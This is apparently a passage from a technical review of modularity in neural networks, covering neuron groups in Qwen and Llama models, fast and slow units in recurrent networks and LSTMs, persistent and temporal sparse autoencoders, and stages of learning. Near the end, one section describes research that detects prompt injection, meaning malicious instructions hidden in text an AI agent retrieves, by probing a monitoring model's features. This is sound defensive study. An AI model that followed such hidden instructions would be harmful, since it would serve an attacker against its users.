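In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (March 2026), Yu, Li and colleagues used an algorithm to find categories in Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. The two studies above began instead with categories that people had chosen. Yu and Li's team recorded how strongly each neuron responded to each of thousands of texts, relative to its own usual level. The algorithm then sorted the neurons and the texts into the same number of groups, pairing each group of neurons with a group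 of texts.

The method tries to maximise the average activation inside paired groups of neurons and texts, multiplied by a score that penalises very small groups. It moves one neuron at a time to the group that increases this product most, does the same for the texts, and repeats both steps until no neuron or text changes group. The groups it found include programming, mathematics and writing. When allowed 20 groups instead of 10, it split writing into creative, formal and professional writing.

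Yu, Li and colleagues call these modules decoupled, but the algorithm produces part of that result. It assigns every neuron to exactly one group, so the groups can't overlap. A chart of activations also shows strong responses inside the paired groups and weak ones elsewhere, which is what the algorithm maximises. They compare the algorithm with other clustering methods but don't run it on shuffled activations, so it is unclear how much structure it would find by chance.

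A fairer test used the groups' average activations to identify which of seven categories a new text belonged to. With 15 groups in the largest model, a simple classifier was right 82% of the time, compared with 79% for groups from k-means, a standard clustering method. The groups therefore carry information about the text, but only slightly more than the k-means groups do. The researchers performed no ablations, so their evidence shows only what the groups respond to. Armstrong and colleagues had the same kind of evidence for school subjects when a classifier could identify them.

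The groups also reflect the kind of text at least as much as the kind of thinking. One division produced five groups: prompts that assign the model a role, short direct requests, text in languages other than English, creative writing, and programming problems. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' finding that activity separates languages and code far better than subjects. *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) also reports distinct clusters of modules with different patterns of skills, but not the sharply localised specialisation seen in some brains. It compares the models to the more distributed brains of birds and small mammals, whereas Han and colleagues see a match with the specialised networks of the human brain.

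### Neurons that every task needs

Groups of neurons can have separate effects and still depend on something they share. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact*, searched for neurons that are among the most active on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and multilingual prompts alike. They count a row or column of any weight matrix as a neuron, including those in attention layers. They found 90 such neurons among more than a million in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Setting these 90 to zero reduced the model's score to zero on all four benchmarks, while removing 90 random neurons changed little. Holding the 90 at their average value did as much damage, so the model depends on their exact activations from token to token.

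A score of zero on a test with four options is worse than guessing, so the model must have stopped producing usable answers, even if it retained the relevant information. In another model, Qwen3-8B, all the scores fell to zero even though it predicted ordinary text only slightly worse than before. The experiment shows that everything the model does in these tests depends on a few neurons, but not that those neurons store its abilities.

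Neither main study would have counted many neurons of this kind. Armstrong and colleagues first set aside the most active 0.1% of neurons, because removing them harms every domain. Ji and colleagues found that their neurons have strong, steady activations. These activations would differ little between two similar prompts, so attribution patching would give the neurons low scores. The separation in both studies is therefore mostly among the remaining neurons.

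Sharing also varies between models. *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026) compares the most influential 0.5% of neurons for seven tasks, including legal and mathematical ones. In two Gemma models, at least 5% of the selected neurons were common to several tasks. In GPT-OSS-20B, a test of everyday physical knowledge shared almost none of its selected neurons with the other six tasks. Counting shared components also doesn't show whether they do the same job in each task. *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models* (2026) points out that an attention head used in several tasks may respond to different facts in each, and that its output may affect later components differently.

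### Separate effects on scores are not yet near-decomposability

Simon's argument depends on weak interactions between parts, and the small losses across domains are evidence of them. But accuracy is a coarse measure. Han and colleagues count an answer as correct if the model prefers it to the alternative, so an ablation could lower the model's confidence in every answer from 95% to 55% without changing the score.

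Their tasks also test one kind of reasoning at a time. Han and colleagues give the example of a detective novel, where predicting the next word can require logic to narrow down the suspects, social reasoning to find a motive, and physical reasoning to check whether a bullet could have come through the window. Parts that look independent on simple tasks might interact strongly on one like this. Researchers could test this by removing the social neurons while the model works on a problem that needs both social and physical reasoning, then checking whether the physical neurons still behave normally.

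Nobody in these studies replaced a group's output with a summary, so the results can't show whether the groups affect each other only through aggregate variables. Han and colleagues list the flow of information between domains as future work.

The studies also can't show whether one group of neurons changes faster than another, because that would require following the activations from token to token. Han and colleagues used only the last token before the answer. Armstrong and colleagues, and Yu, Li and colleagues, averaged over whole texts.

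## Do networks keep fast-changing and slow-changing information apart?

Some information in a text, such as whether the current word is a verb, changes from word to word, while other information, such as the topic, can stay the same for pages. If a network kept the two kinds in separate parts with weak links between them, researchers could study each part on its own timescale. Recurrent networks are the best place to start looking for this separation, because disturbances in them have actual decay rates.

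### Slow points

To measure a decay rate, one first has to find a state near which the network settles. David Sussillo and Omri Barak published the standard search method in 2013. For a network with the update $h(t+1) = F(h(t), u)$, they hold the input $u$ constant and measure how far a state would move in one step:

$$q(h) = \tfrac12\,\lVert F(h,u) - h\rVert^2.$$

They start from states that the trained network visits and adjust each state by gradient descent to reduce $q$, keeping the weights fixed. A state where $q$ is zero is a fixed point. A state where $q$ is very small but above zero is a slow point, near which the network's state changes very slowly.

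For a small displacement $\delta$ from a slow point $h^*$, the update is approximately

$$\delta(t+1) \approx J\,\delta(t) + \big[F(h^*,u) - h^*\big],$$

where $J$ is the matrix of partial derivatives at $h^*$. The term in brackets is the drift. Since the drift is tiny, the eigenvalues of $J$ give usable time constants for as long as the state stays nearby.

Suppose a one-unit network has the update $h \to h + h^2 + 0.001$. It has no fixed point, because $h^2 + 0.001$ is never zero, so a search for exact fixed points would find nothing. But the state takes about 80 steps to get from $-0.1$ to $0.1$, so the network could use this region as a memory that lasts for dozens of steps.

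Sussillo and Barak tried the method on networks that had learned to store three on/off values. They found eight stable fixed points, one for each combination of values, along with saddle points that guide the state from one combination to another. The method explains how a network remembers, but it doesn't divide the network into parts, because a slow direction is usually a combination of many units, most of which also take part in fast directions. The same was true of the building with no inner walls, whose slow variable was the average of all four cubicles.

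Inferring separate timescales from modules is safer than inferring modules from separate timescales. In 2009 Pan and Sinha showed that random networks built from modules have fast processes inside the modules and slow ones between them. They found this for processes as different as synchronisation, diffusion and the alignment of magnetic spins, which suggests that the wiring produces the separation, although none of these networks were trained.

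Trained networks seem to be organised by the computations they perform. In 2024 Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo studied recurrent networks trained on many cognitive tasks similar to those of Yang and colleagues, and looked for fixed and slow points in each task. The networks reused patterns such as attractors, decision boundaries and rotations, which the researchers call dynamical motifs. For example, tasks that required remembering a direction used the same ring of nearly stationary states. When the units could only have positive activations, each motif relied on a cluster of units, and removing a cluster harmed performance on the tasks that used its motif.

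This is good evidence that the networks have parts, but the parts don't divide into slow and fast ones. A single memory motif contains both a slow direction around the ring and fast directions that pull the state back onto the ring.

### Giving some units a longer memory

One can also build the two speeds in and see what training does with them. Kurikawa (2025), in *Slow and Fast Neurons Cooperate in Contextual Working Memory through Timescale Diversity*, trained networks of 200 units in which 160 were fast and 40 slow. Each unit followed the equation

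$$\tau_i \frac{dx_i}{dt} = \tanh\Big(\sum_j J_{ij}x_j + \text{input}_i\Big) - x_i,$$

so its activation moves towards a target set by the other units and the input, with time constant $\tau_i$. Training could change the connections but not the time constants. In each trial the network received a context signal and then two cues, and the context determined which output it should produce if the cues matched.

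Networks learned fastest and most reliably when the slow units' time constant was about ten times that of the fast units. When all units had the same time constant, no network reached the target accuracy. The best ratio probably depends on how long the task's delays are.

The fast units responded more strongly than the slow units to every signal in the task. For the context signal, the largest difference between the two contexts averaged about 0.8 in fast units and 0.5 in slow ones. But in every network, silencing ten slow units increased the error more than silencing ten fast ones. Kurikawa concludes that fast units encode information briefly and slow units hold on to it.

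The comparison overstates how special the slow units are. Ten units are a quarter of the slow group but only a sixteenth of the fast group, so the remaining fast units were more likely to make up for the loss. Silencing a quarter of each group would be a fairer test of a claim about the groups, although the published result does show that a typical slow unit matters more than a typical fast one.

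Kurikawa also measured how quickly each unit's activity changed during the task. The average timescale of activity was about 38 for slow units and 23 for fast ones, so a tenfold difference in time constants produced less than a twofold difference in activity. (Elsewhere the paper gives 59 for the slow units at the same setting, which would still be only about a 2.6-fold difference.) Kurikawa attributes this to the structure of the task, which makes all the units change when the signals do. Coupling probably contributes as well. A fast unit that takes its input from slow units changes only as fast as they do, so its activity can be slow even though its time constant is short.

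### Slow units in older language models

Before transformers, most language models were long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. Each unit in an LSTM has a memory cell with the update

$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde c_t,$$

where $\tilde c_t$ is new information, and the forget gate $f_t$ and the input gate $i_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recalculates at each word. In 2020 two groups measured how long these units remember, using quite different methods.

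Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, averaged each unit's forget gate over test sentences and used the eigenvalue formula to convert that average into a timescale. More than 90% of the units had a timescale below 10 words, and the longest was about 150 words. This method ignores information that leaves a cell and returns through other units.

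Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, instead measured how long a unit's activation depends on earlier text, by whatever route. They took 77 long sentences from *Anna Karenina*, each split at a comma followed by "and". The model read the second half of each sentence once after its real first half and again after each of 30 random ones. Any difference in a unit's activation during the second half must come from the earlier text. They defined the unit's timescale as the time this difference takes to fall to half its starting size.

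Of the 635 upper-layer units with a measurable timescale, about 70% had a half-time under 3 words and about 13% had one over 7 words. If the decay is roughly exponential, a half-time of 7 words corresponds to a time constant of about 10 words, so the two studies found similarly small shares of slow units in different models.

Chien and colleagues then found that units with longer timescales tended to have more strong connections to the gates of other units (a correlation of 0.31). Nine units, mostly with medium or long timescales, formed a densely connected core, which the researchers call controllers. Another ten, which they call integrators, had long timescales and a pattern of connections close to the network's average. They removed each group and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random units.

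| Units removed | Probability of the correct word, all words | Probability of the correct word, last word of each sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | Fell more than with random units | Fell less than with random units |
| Integrators | Fell less than with random units | Fell slightly more than with random units |

This looks like a lopsided double dissociation. Across batches of text, the controllers differed from random units by nearly five standard deviations on all words, while the integrators differed by only a third of a standard deviation on last words. Both groups were slow, so the experiment doesn't test whether slow units are separate from fast ones.

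The connections suggest that fast-changing and slow-changing information aren't kept apart. In Simon's building, slow variables arise where coupling is weak, but here many of the slow units are among those that influence others most strongly. They connect to gates, so they help control how quickly other units forget. This pattern may not be general, since it was absent in a smaller LSTM and in a gated recurrent unit network (a related design), even though both also had few slow units.

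Both groups also found that the timescales depend on the text. When Chien and colleagues replaced the comma with a full stop, most units' timescales fell to nearly zero. The same unit can therefore retain information about a clause for many words and lose it when the sentence ends.

Mahto and colleagues trained a second model on artificial text in which each word depended only on the one before. Its timescales clustered around half a word, whereas the model trained on real English had a wide range of them. They had expected this because in real text, the information that one word carries about another falls off as a power of the distance between them. Between 10 and 100 words, a power law with exponent 0.5 falls by a factor of about 3, whereas an exponential with a time constant of 10 falls by a factor of about 8,000. One exponential therefore can't imitate a power law over such a range,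 but an average of many can:

$$t^{-d} \propto \int_0^\infty P(T)\,e^{-t/T}\,dT.$$

The solution for the distribution of timescales $P(T)$ is an inverse gamma distribution, which has many short timescales and a tail of very long ones. This shape also fitted the model trained on English. So a network can develop a few very slow units simply because its training text requires them, whether or not those units form a separate part.

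Mahto and colleagues also trained a new model with its units' timescales fixed in advance. It predicted words slightly better overall than the ordinary model, with the largest gain for rare words. When they removed groups of 50 units from its second layer, removing slow units (timescales of 20 to 300 words) did the most harm to predictions of rare words, and removing the fastest units did the most harm to predictions of the most common words. This is the clearest separation of fast and slow functions in either LSTM study, but the researchers imposed the timescales on this model and did not run the same test on the ordinary one.

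### Features that persist in transformers

A transformer has no memory cells, so researchers look for slow features instead of slow units. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, two dimensions can hold three features if the features' directions are 120 degrees apart and no two features are often active at the same time.

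A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these features. It turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $f$ in which almost every entry is zero, and then rebuilds $x$ from the list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. Training reduces the difference between $x$ and $\hat x$ while allowing only a few features, typically about 20 of 16,384, to be active on a token. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is one feature's direction. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

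Ordinary sparse autoencoders process each token separately. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) first tested whether this loses information, using activations from the middle layers of two open models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. After a feature had been active, the activations of later tokens still pointed further than usual in its direction. This effect faded roughly as a power of the distance in tokens, with an exponent of 0.32 in real documents and about 0.9 in sequences of unrelated sentences. On the fitted curves, the effect at 100 tokens is 23% of its size at one token in real documents, but less than 2% in the unrelated sentences. Knowing which features were active on the previous token reduced the remaining error in reconstructing the current activation by less than 1%.

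Luo and colleagues then gave each feature $j$ a state that carries over from token to token:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j\,h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)}.$$

Here $a_j^{(t)}$ is the feature's activation on the current token, and the autoencoder rebuilds $x$ from the states $h$. Training sets the persistence $\lambda_j$ separately for each feature, between 0 and 0.999, and raises it if remembering the feature helps rebuild later activations.

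Suppose a feature has an activation of 1 on every tenth token and 0 on the others. With a persistence of 0.13, its state rises to about 0.87 on each active token and falls to 0.11 one token later. With a persistence of 0.9, the state stays between 0.06 and 0.15. The same activations therefore produce a state that marks individual tokens when persistence is low, and one that shows the feature has been active recently when persistence is high.

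The eigenvalue formula converts persistence into a time constant. In the table, "slowest example" means the slowest of the features Luo and colleagues list.

| Model and feature | Persistence | Time constant (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, median | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| Pythia-160M, 95th percentile | 0.445 | 1.2 |
| Pythia-160M, slowest example | 0.703 | 2.8 |
| Pythia-12B, median | 0.338 | 0.9 |
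| Pythia-12B, 95th percentile | 0.622 | 2.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B, slowest example | 0.918 | 12 |

Most features retain information for only a token or two, and even a "slow" feature may retain it for only a few. The values are approximate. Three of the five Pythia-160M examples from the slowest 1% have a persistence below the 95th percentile, so the two sets of figures can't come from the same trained autoencoder. The spread changed little when Luo and colleagues varied the initial persistence or the sequence length, which ranged from 32 to 512 tokens. Across ten models, larger ones tended to have more persistent features.

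### What the fast and slow features contain

Luo and colleagues compared the slowest 1% of features with the fastest half. To score how easy a feature is to explain, they had another language model write an explanation from the texts that activate the feature most, then use the explanation to predict when the feature would be active in new text. They also measured each feature's largest jump between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the model's own activations.

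| | Pythia-160M, fast | Pythia-160M, slow | Gemma-2-2B, fast | Gemma-2-2B, slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation score | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Largest jump in the state | 0.195 | 0.047 | 0.175 | 0.034 |
| Largest jump in the activation | 0.215 | 0.206 | 0.202 | 0.263 |

Fast features are easier to explain from local text than slow ones. Typical fast features respond to the word "function" in computer code or to the phrase "U.S. Pat. No.", whereas slow ones respond to passages about cosmology or ethnic discrimination. Fast features are also active more often than expected on nouns, and slow ones on punctuation and conjunctions. Because the explanation scores use the activations $a$, they measure how predictable a feature's triggers are and are weak evidence of what its state contains.

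The last two rows of the table matter more for separability. The states of slow features are very smooth, but their activations jump roughly as much as those of fast features, and more in Gemma. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the states are smooth partly by construction, because the update multiplies every new activation by $1-\lambda_j$.

To find out what the slow states contain, they joined exam questions on different subjects into one text and trained a simple classifier to identify the current subject from the features. Its score is the probability that it ranks a token from a given subject above one from another subject, so 0.5 is chance. In Gemma, the slowest 1% of features scored 0.80, compared with 0.56 for a random 1% and 0.83 for all the features. The slowest 1% therefore contained nearly all the information about the subject, and the method had found these features without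 being told the subjects.

A comparison with simple averaging makes this less surprising. Luo and colleagues took an ordinary sparse autoencoder, whose features together scored 0.79, and applied a moving average with a persistence of 0.9 to every feature. The score rose to 0.91, higher than that of the persistent autoencoder. Any running average of the words in a passage indicates its topic well, so a slow state can track the topic even if the model doesn't keep topics in a special place. The persistent autoencoder is much better at concentrating the information in a few features and at rebuilding the activations, capturing 73% of their variance compared with 25% for the moving average.

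The source of the concentration is less clear. When Luo and colleagues kept the ordinary features fixed and learned only a persistence for each, the slowest 1% of features scored just 0.55. The slow topic features appeared only when the features and their persistence were trained together. Joint training may find real directions that ordinary autoencoders miss, or it may construct directions that are convenient to average. Training a persistent autoencoder on a transformer with random weights would be a useful check, because it would show how many slow topic features the method finds when the model has learned nothing.

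### Methods that ask for slowness

Two earlier methods build the distinction into their design. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, reserve 20% of the features for slow, high-level information. They add a term to the training error that compares these features on neighbouring tokens. For text $i$ in a batch, half of the term is

$$-\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_j \exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},\,z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)},$$

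where $z$ lists the reserved features and $s$ measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The other half swaps the roles of the two tokens. The term is small when a token resembles its neighbour more than it resembles tokens from other texts. With two texts and similarities of 0.9 to the neighbour and 0.1 to the other text, it is 0.37. If the features never changed at all, both similarities would be 1 and the term would be 0.69, so the autoencoder gains nothing by keeping the features constant.

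The reserved features grouped tokens by subject and by the question they came from, while the remaining features grouped them by part of speech, though the training used no labels for either grouping. The smoothness of the reserved features is expected, since a term in the training objective rewards it. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced that term with a plain penalty on changes between neighbouring tokens, the reserved features in Pythia-160M became much less smooth and carried less information about the subject. Comparing each token with a random recent one, instead of its neighbour, made the features more useful for identifying the question and less useful for identifying parts of speech.

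The division may also be hard to reproduce. Luo and colleagues trained their own temporal autoencoders and got the same smoothness scores for Gemma as Bhalla and colleagues. For Pythia-160M, though, they found the reserved features less smooth than the others (0.18 compared with 0.11, where lower is smoother), while Bhalla and colleagues had reported 0.09 and 0.17.

The other method divides the activation before it looks for features. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) use attention over earlier tokens to predict as much of the current activation as possible. They treat the predictable component as the slow information and search for sparse features only in what remains. They do this because a context of 500 tokens can account for up to 80% of the variance of a token's activation. Some of this is inevitable, because 500 earlier vectors span up to 500 directions regardless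 of their content. The paper also reports that the predictable component follows the events of a story, and that the activations take up more dimensions as a text goes on, which a fixed limit of 20 features per token doesn't allow for.

Here too, the method defines what counts as slow. It makes the two components perpendicular at every token, which guarantees their geometric separation. The predictable component is also far from a short summary. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, the combined code used to rebuild an activation had 2,700 to 3,700 active entries per token.

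### From a slow feature to a separate part

A feature can change slowly just because the text does. For example, a feature that detects biological words and has no memory will be active on and off for thousands of tokens in a biology article, and its average activation will hardly change until the article ends. The controls in these studies suggest that the text explains much of the slowness. The LSTM trained on artificial text without long-range structure developed almost no slow units, and feature directions in transformers faded much faster when the sentences came from unrelated documents.

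Some of the slowness comes from the models themselves. Bhalla and colleagues joined unrelated texts and found that some features stayed active after the topic changed. Their autoencoder has no memory, so the language model must still have been representing the earlier text. This could be measured properly by adapting the experiment by Chien and colleagues to give a transformer the same passage after different introductions and record how long each feature's activation depends on the introduction. None of the three studies of transformer features ran this test, which would remove the contribution of the current text and give every feature a timescale that doesn't depend on an autoencoder's bias toward smoothness.

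Even a feature that passed this test might not be slow in Simon's sense. A heated room in his building stays warm because its next temperature depends on its present one. The activations after layer 8 of a transformer don't depend on each other in this way. Each token's activations there are computed from lower layers, at that token and earlier ones, so changing an earlier token's activations after layer 8 leaves later tokens' activations at the same depth unchanged (unless it changes the text that the model goes on to write). A topic feature stays active because the model recomputes the topic at every token by attending to earlier text. The persistence $\lambda_j$ therefore summarizes how activations tend to follow one another, but doesn't measure how quickly the model would recover from a disturbance.

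The slow and fast features also share the same activations. Pythia-160M's activations have 768 dimensions at each token, and the autoencoders describe them with 16,384 features, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. If a slow direction and a fast one are 60 degrees apart, adding 1 unit along the slow direction adds half a unit along the fast one. Later layers take the whole vector as input and can combine the two. Sorting features by speed therefore doesn't show how strongly the fast and slow ones affect each other.

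Only interventions can settle that, and few have been done on transformers. Bhalla and colleagues steered a model by adding a feature's direction to its activations while it wrote. Across 30 features, steering with the reserved slow features changed the meaning of the text with less loss of coherence than steering with features from ordinary autoencoders. Steering with the ordinary features often made the model repeat particular words. The slow directions therefore influence what the model writes, but the researchers did not measure whether steering also disturbed the fast features.

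Luo and colleagues tested their features on prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in text that an AI agent retrieves. They gave Gemma-2-2B records of another model's work and prompted it to classify whether an injection had occurred. They included only failed attacks, so that the other model's later behaviour wouldn't reveal the injection. A classifier trained on the activations at the end of the retrieved text worked best with fast features, but slow features gave the clearer signal up to 350 tokens later.

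Memory in the autoencoder can explain only part of this. At a persistence of 0.918, the highest in Luo and colleagues' list of examples, a state keeps about 1% of its value after 50 tokens. Unless the slow group contains features with much longer memories, later tokens must have reactivated the same features. They also expect reactivation to contribute.

They then combined the 128 features most useful to the classifier into one direction and added or subtracted it at the last token before Gemma's answer. The direction built from slow features shifted the answer most, and most consistently. Because they changed only one token, the result shows that Gemma uses this direction when it answers, but not that Gemma had been storing the information there earlier. Luo and colleagues also note that they changed only the monitoring model, so they can't say whether slow features affect what an agent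 does.

The missing experiment is a double dissociation between slow and fast features. Researchers would remove the slow features' directions from a transformer's activations at every token and check whether its text drifts off topic but stays grammatical, then remove the fast features' directions instead and check for the reverse. The two groups removed should account for equal shares of the activations' variance, or removing the larger group would do more harm just because it is larger. Researchers should also record the fast features while the slow ones are removed. If the fast features changed a great deal while the grammar stayed correct, the two groups would still be strongly coupled, and researchers could not study either one alone.

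## Do abilities learned at different speeds end up in separate parts?

The fast and slow variables in the previous section were activations, which change while a trained network processes text. During training the weights change too, and some abilities appear thousands of steps before others. If each ability occupied its own part of the network, researchers could find the parts by saving copies of the network during training (checkpoints) and noting what changed when. One simplified kind of network learns its abilities one after another and keeps them in separate parts, but not because it learns them at different speeds. In transformers, an ability that appears late often relies on one that appeared early.

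### A network whose learning has an exact solution

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear function between them. Such a network can compute only what a single matrix can, but it learns quite differently because its layers are multiplied together.

Suppose a network learns facts about a canary, a ladybird, a rose and a daisy. It has one input per item and 17 outputs, one per feature, with a target of ½ if the item has the feature and −½ if it doesn't. Sixteen features, such as having legs, distinguish the two animals from the two plants. The seventeenth, being red, distinguishes the ladybird and the rose from the other two. Singular value decomposition splits this table of facts into two independent patterns: the difference between animals and plants, with a strength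 of $\sqrt{16} = 4$, and redness, with a strength of 1.

In the simplest case the network stores a pattern of strength $s$ with two weights, $a$ into the hidden layer and $b$ out of it. Gradient descent changes them at the rates

$$T\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad T\frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab),$$

where $t$ counts passes through the training examples and the time constant $T$ is 1 divided by the learning rate. Each weight grows in proportion to the other, so two tiny weights grow slowly at first. If they start out equal, the stored strength $u = ab$ follows the curve

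$$u(t) = \frac{sE}{E - 1 + s/u_0}, \qquad E = e^{2st/T},$$

where $u_0$ is its starting size. The next table uses $u_0 = 0.001$.

| Strength of pattern | 10% learned | Half learned | 90% learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $0.76\,T$ | $1.04\,T$ | $1.31\,T$ |
| 1 | $2.35\,T$ | $3.45\,T$ | $4.55\,T$ |

With a learning rate of 0.001, the network has half learned the difference between animals and plants after about 1,040 passes, and redness after about 3,450. When it has learned 90% of the strong pattern, it has learned just over 1% of the weak one. The difference in timing depends on having more than one layer. With a single layer of weights, the equation for each pattern is $T\,dw/dt = s - w$, and the network has half learned both after $0.69\,T$.

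*Neural networks* (2023), a review, describes later work in which linear networks reproduced several features of how children learn concepts, such as picking up broad distinctions before finer ones.

A real hidden layer has many neurons, so $a$ and $b$ become lists of weights, one pair of lists for each pattern. If we number the animal pattern 1 and redness 2, the redness weights into the hidden layer change at the rate

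$$T\frac{da_2}{dt} = (s_2 - a_2\cdot b_2)\,b_2 - (a_2\cdot b_1)\,b_1.$$

The last term contains the influence of the animal pattern, and the equation for $b_2$ has a similar one. Saxe and colleagues obtained the exact solution by aligning the starting weights with the patterns, so that both lists for one pattern point in the same direction, perpendicular to the direction for every other pattern. The last term then starts at zero and stays there, so the network learns each pattern independently of the others.

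The finished network has perfectly separate parts. Each part is a direction in the hidden layer that may involve all the layer's neurons, so finding it takes a rotation like the ones Saha and colleagues used. Removing one direction deletes one pattern and leaves the other untouched. But the difference in learning speed didn't cause this separation. If the two patterns had nearly equal strengths, the network would learn them at almost the same time, and they would be just as separate.

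### When the patterns overlap at the start

Ordinary training starts from random weights, which aren't aligned with any of the patterns to be learned. Suppose the weights for redness start at 45 degrees to the direction of the animal pattern. Once the network has learned the animal pattern, the last term in the equation drives the component of the redness weights along that direction to zero. Only the perpendicular half of $u_0$ can still grow, so the network is halfway through learning redness at about $3.80\,T$ instead of $3.45\,T$.

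When Saxe and colleagues simulated networks with small random starting weights, competition between patterns delayed learning, but the learning curves stayed close to the exact solution. A nonlinear network with tanh neurons had similar curves on the same data, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task. The competition also pushes the patterns' directions apart, so a network's parts can end up nearly perpendicular even though they interfered with each other while they formed.

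Less favourable conditions weaken this result. With large starting weights, the trained network can store its patterns along skewed directions, which a rotation can't separate. With fewer hidden neurons than patterns, the network keeps only the strongest patterns. If the network for the four living things had one hidden neuron, it would never learn which of them are red.

### Layers that move at different speeds

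Nonlinear networks can also lose what they have learned. In *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) analysed a network with two layers of weights whose task depends on a single direction in the input. They describe training with two numbers. The alignment $R$ measures how closely the first-layer weights point in that direction, from 0 at the start to 1 for a perfect match, and $a$ is the size of the second-layer weights. In their simulations, $R$ changes quickly and $a$ changes slowly.

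A small example shows how the slow phase can undo the fast one. Let $z$ be the input's component along the important direction, and let the target be $z - (z^2 - 1)$. Each neuron applies the function $z + (z^2 - 1)$ to its own weighted sum, so it bends upwards where the target bends downwards. For a very wide network, the equations are then

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = a(1-R^2)\big[(1 - 4R) - a(R + 4R^3)\big], \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = (R - 2R^2) - a(R^2 + 2R^4).$$

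At the start $R = 0$, so $dR/dt$ equals $a$ and $da/dt$ is zero, and only the alignment changes. If $a$ starts at 4, the alignment rises to about 0.12 within 0.1 units of time. The bracket in the first equation is then close to zero, and the fast phase ends. From then on $a$ grows slowly, and as it grows, the alignment that makes the bracket zero shrinks. After roughly 600 units of time, the alignment has fallen by half, and it continues towards zero.

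Meanwhile the network's predictions keep improving. Its output is $aRz + aR^2(z^2-1)$. The first term should be close to $z$, and the second, which has the wrong sign, should be small. A large $a$ with a small $R$ achieves both. The mean squared error starts at 3, falls to about 2.5 when the alignment peaks and about 2.25 when the alignment has halved, and approaches 2. You therefore can't tell from the error alone that the first layer is losing the feature it had learned.

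Imai and colleagues prove that the equations describe the network exactly in the limit of unlimited input dimensions, batch size and width, given their assumptions about the data and starting weights. They assume that the two speeds are far apart throughout training because simulations show it, and can derive this only when the alignment is small. Given that assumption, they prove when unlearning occurs and how fast. In the example, $R$ eventually shrinks in proportion to $t^{-1/3}$. Simulations of real networks with 500 and 1,000 hidden neurons behaved similarly over 10,000 steps. Whether a network keeps the feature depends on the target, the neurons' nonlinear function and the starting size of the second layer. When a network keeps it, the error can fall in steps.

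The two layers learn at different speeds, but they are not separate parts. After the fast phase, $a$ determines $R$ almost completely, so the first layer alone is not enough to predict the alignment. The first layer is also not always the faster one, since Berthier and colleagues assumed the opposite order in an earlier analysis.

### Induction heads and grokking

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described how transformers abruptly gain the ability to continue repeated sequences during training. The attention heads that do this are called induction heads. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, an induction head raises the probability of "Dalloway". It depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds a record of the preceding token to each token's vector. At the second "Mrs", the induction head attends to "Dalloway" because that token's vector contains a record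 of "Mrs".

Neither head can do this job alone, so a head that looks for the records gains little until another head writes them. In Saxe's equations, each weight likewise grows in proportion to the other. This mutual dependence may be one reason the ability appears so abruptly, although attention heads are much more complicated than the two weights in those equations.

In 2022 Power and colleagues trained small networks on tables of arithmetic and found that some answered every training question correctly long before they could answer new ones. This delay is called grokking. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer that had learned modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock face. A general method had been developing gradually in the weights while the network still failed on new questions. Accuracy on those questions rose sharply late in training, as the network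 discarded its memorised answers.

A fast memorising mechanism and a slow general one affect how each other learns, even if they are separate parts that share no weights, because both contribute to the same outputs. Suppose the correct output is $s$ and the two mechanisms contribute $m$ and $g$. Gradient descent adjusts both according to the remaining error, $s - m - g$. Once memorisation has brought $m$ close to $s$, almost no error remains to drive $g$. Something else then has to favour the general method, such as a penalty on large weights, which shrinks the mechanism that needs larger weights to produce the same output.

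### Stages of learning in language models

Developmental interpretability applies this kind of study to training as a whole. One approach is to compare a model's predictions with simple statistics of its training text. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports that models' predictions first come to depend mainly on the frequency of single words. At that point, a few simple measures such as word frequency explain 86% to 98% of the variance in the log-probabilities that models assign to words. Later, the predictions depend less on word frequency and more on five-word sequences.

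*Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) links the order of learning to layers in a transformer trained on artificial data. At first, the model uses statistics of two or three neighbouring tokens, and only the first layers are active. Deeper structure in the data comes later and occupies the middle layers, and the second half of the network then refines the prediction. The early and late abilities are in different layers in this model, but each layer feeds into the next, so a change in the first layers can affect all the later ones.

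### The local learning coefficient

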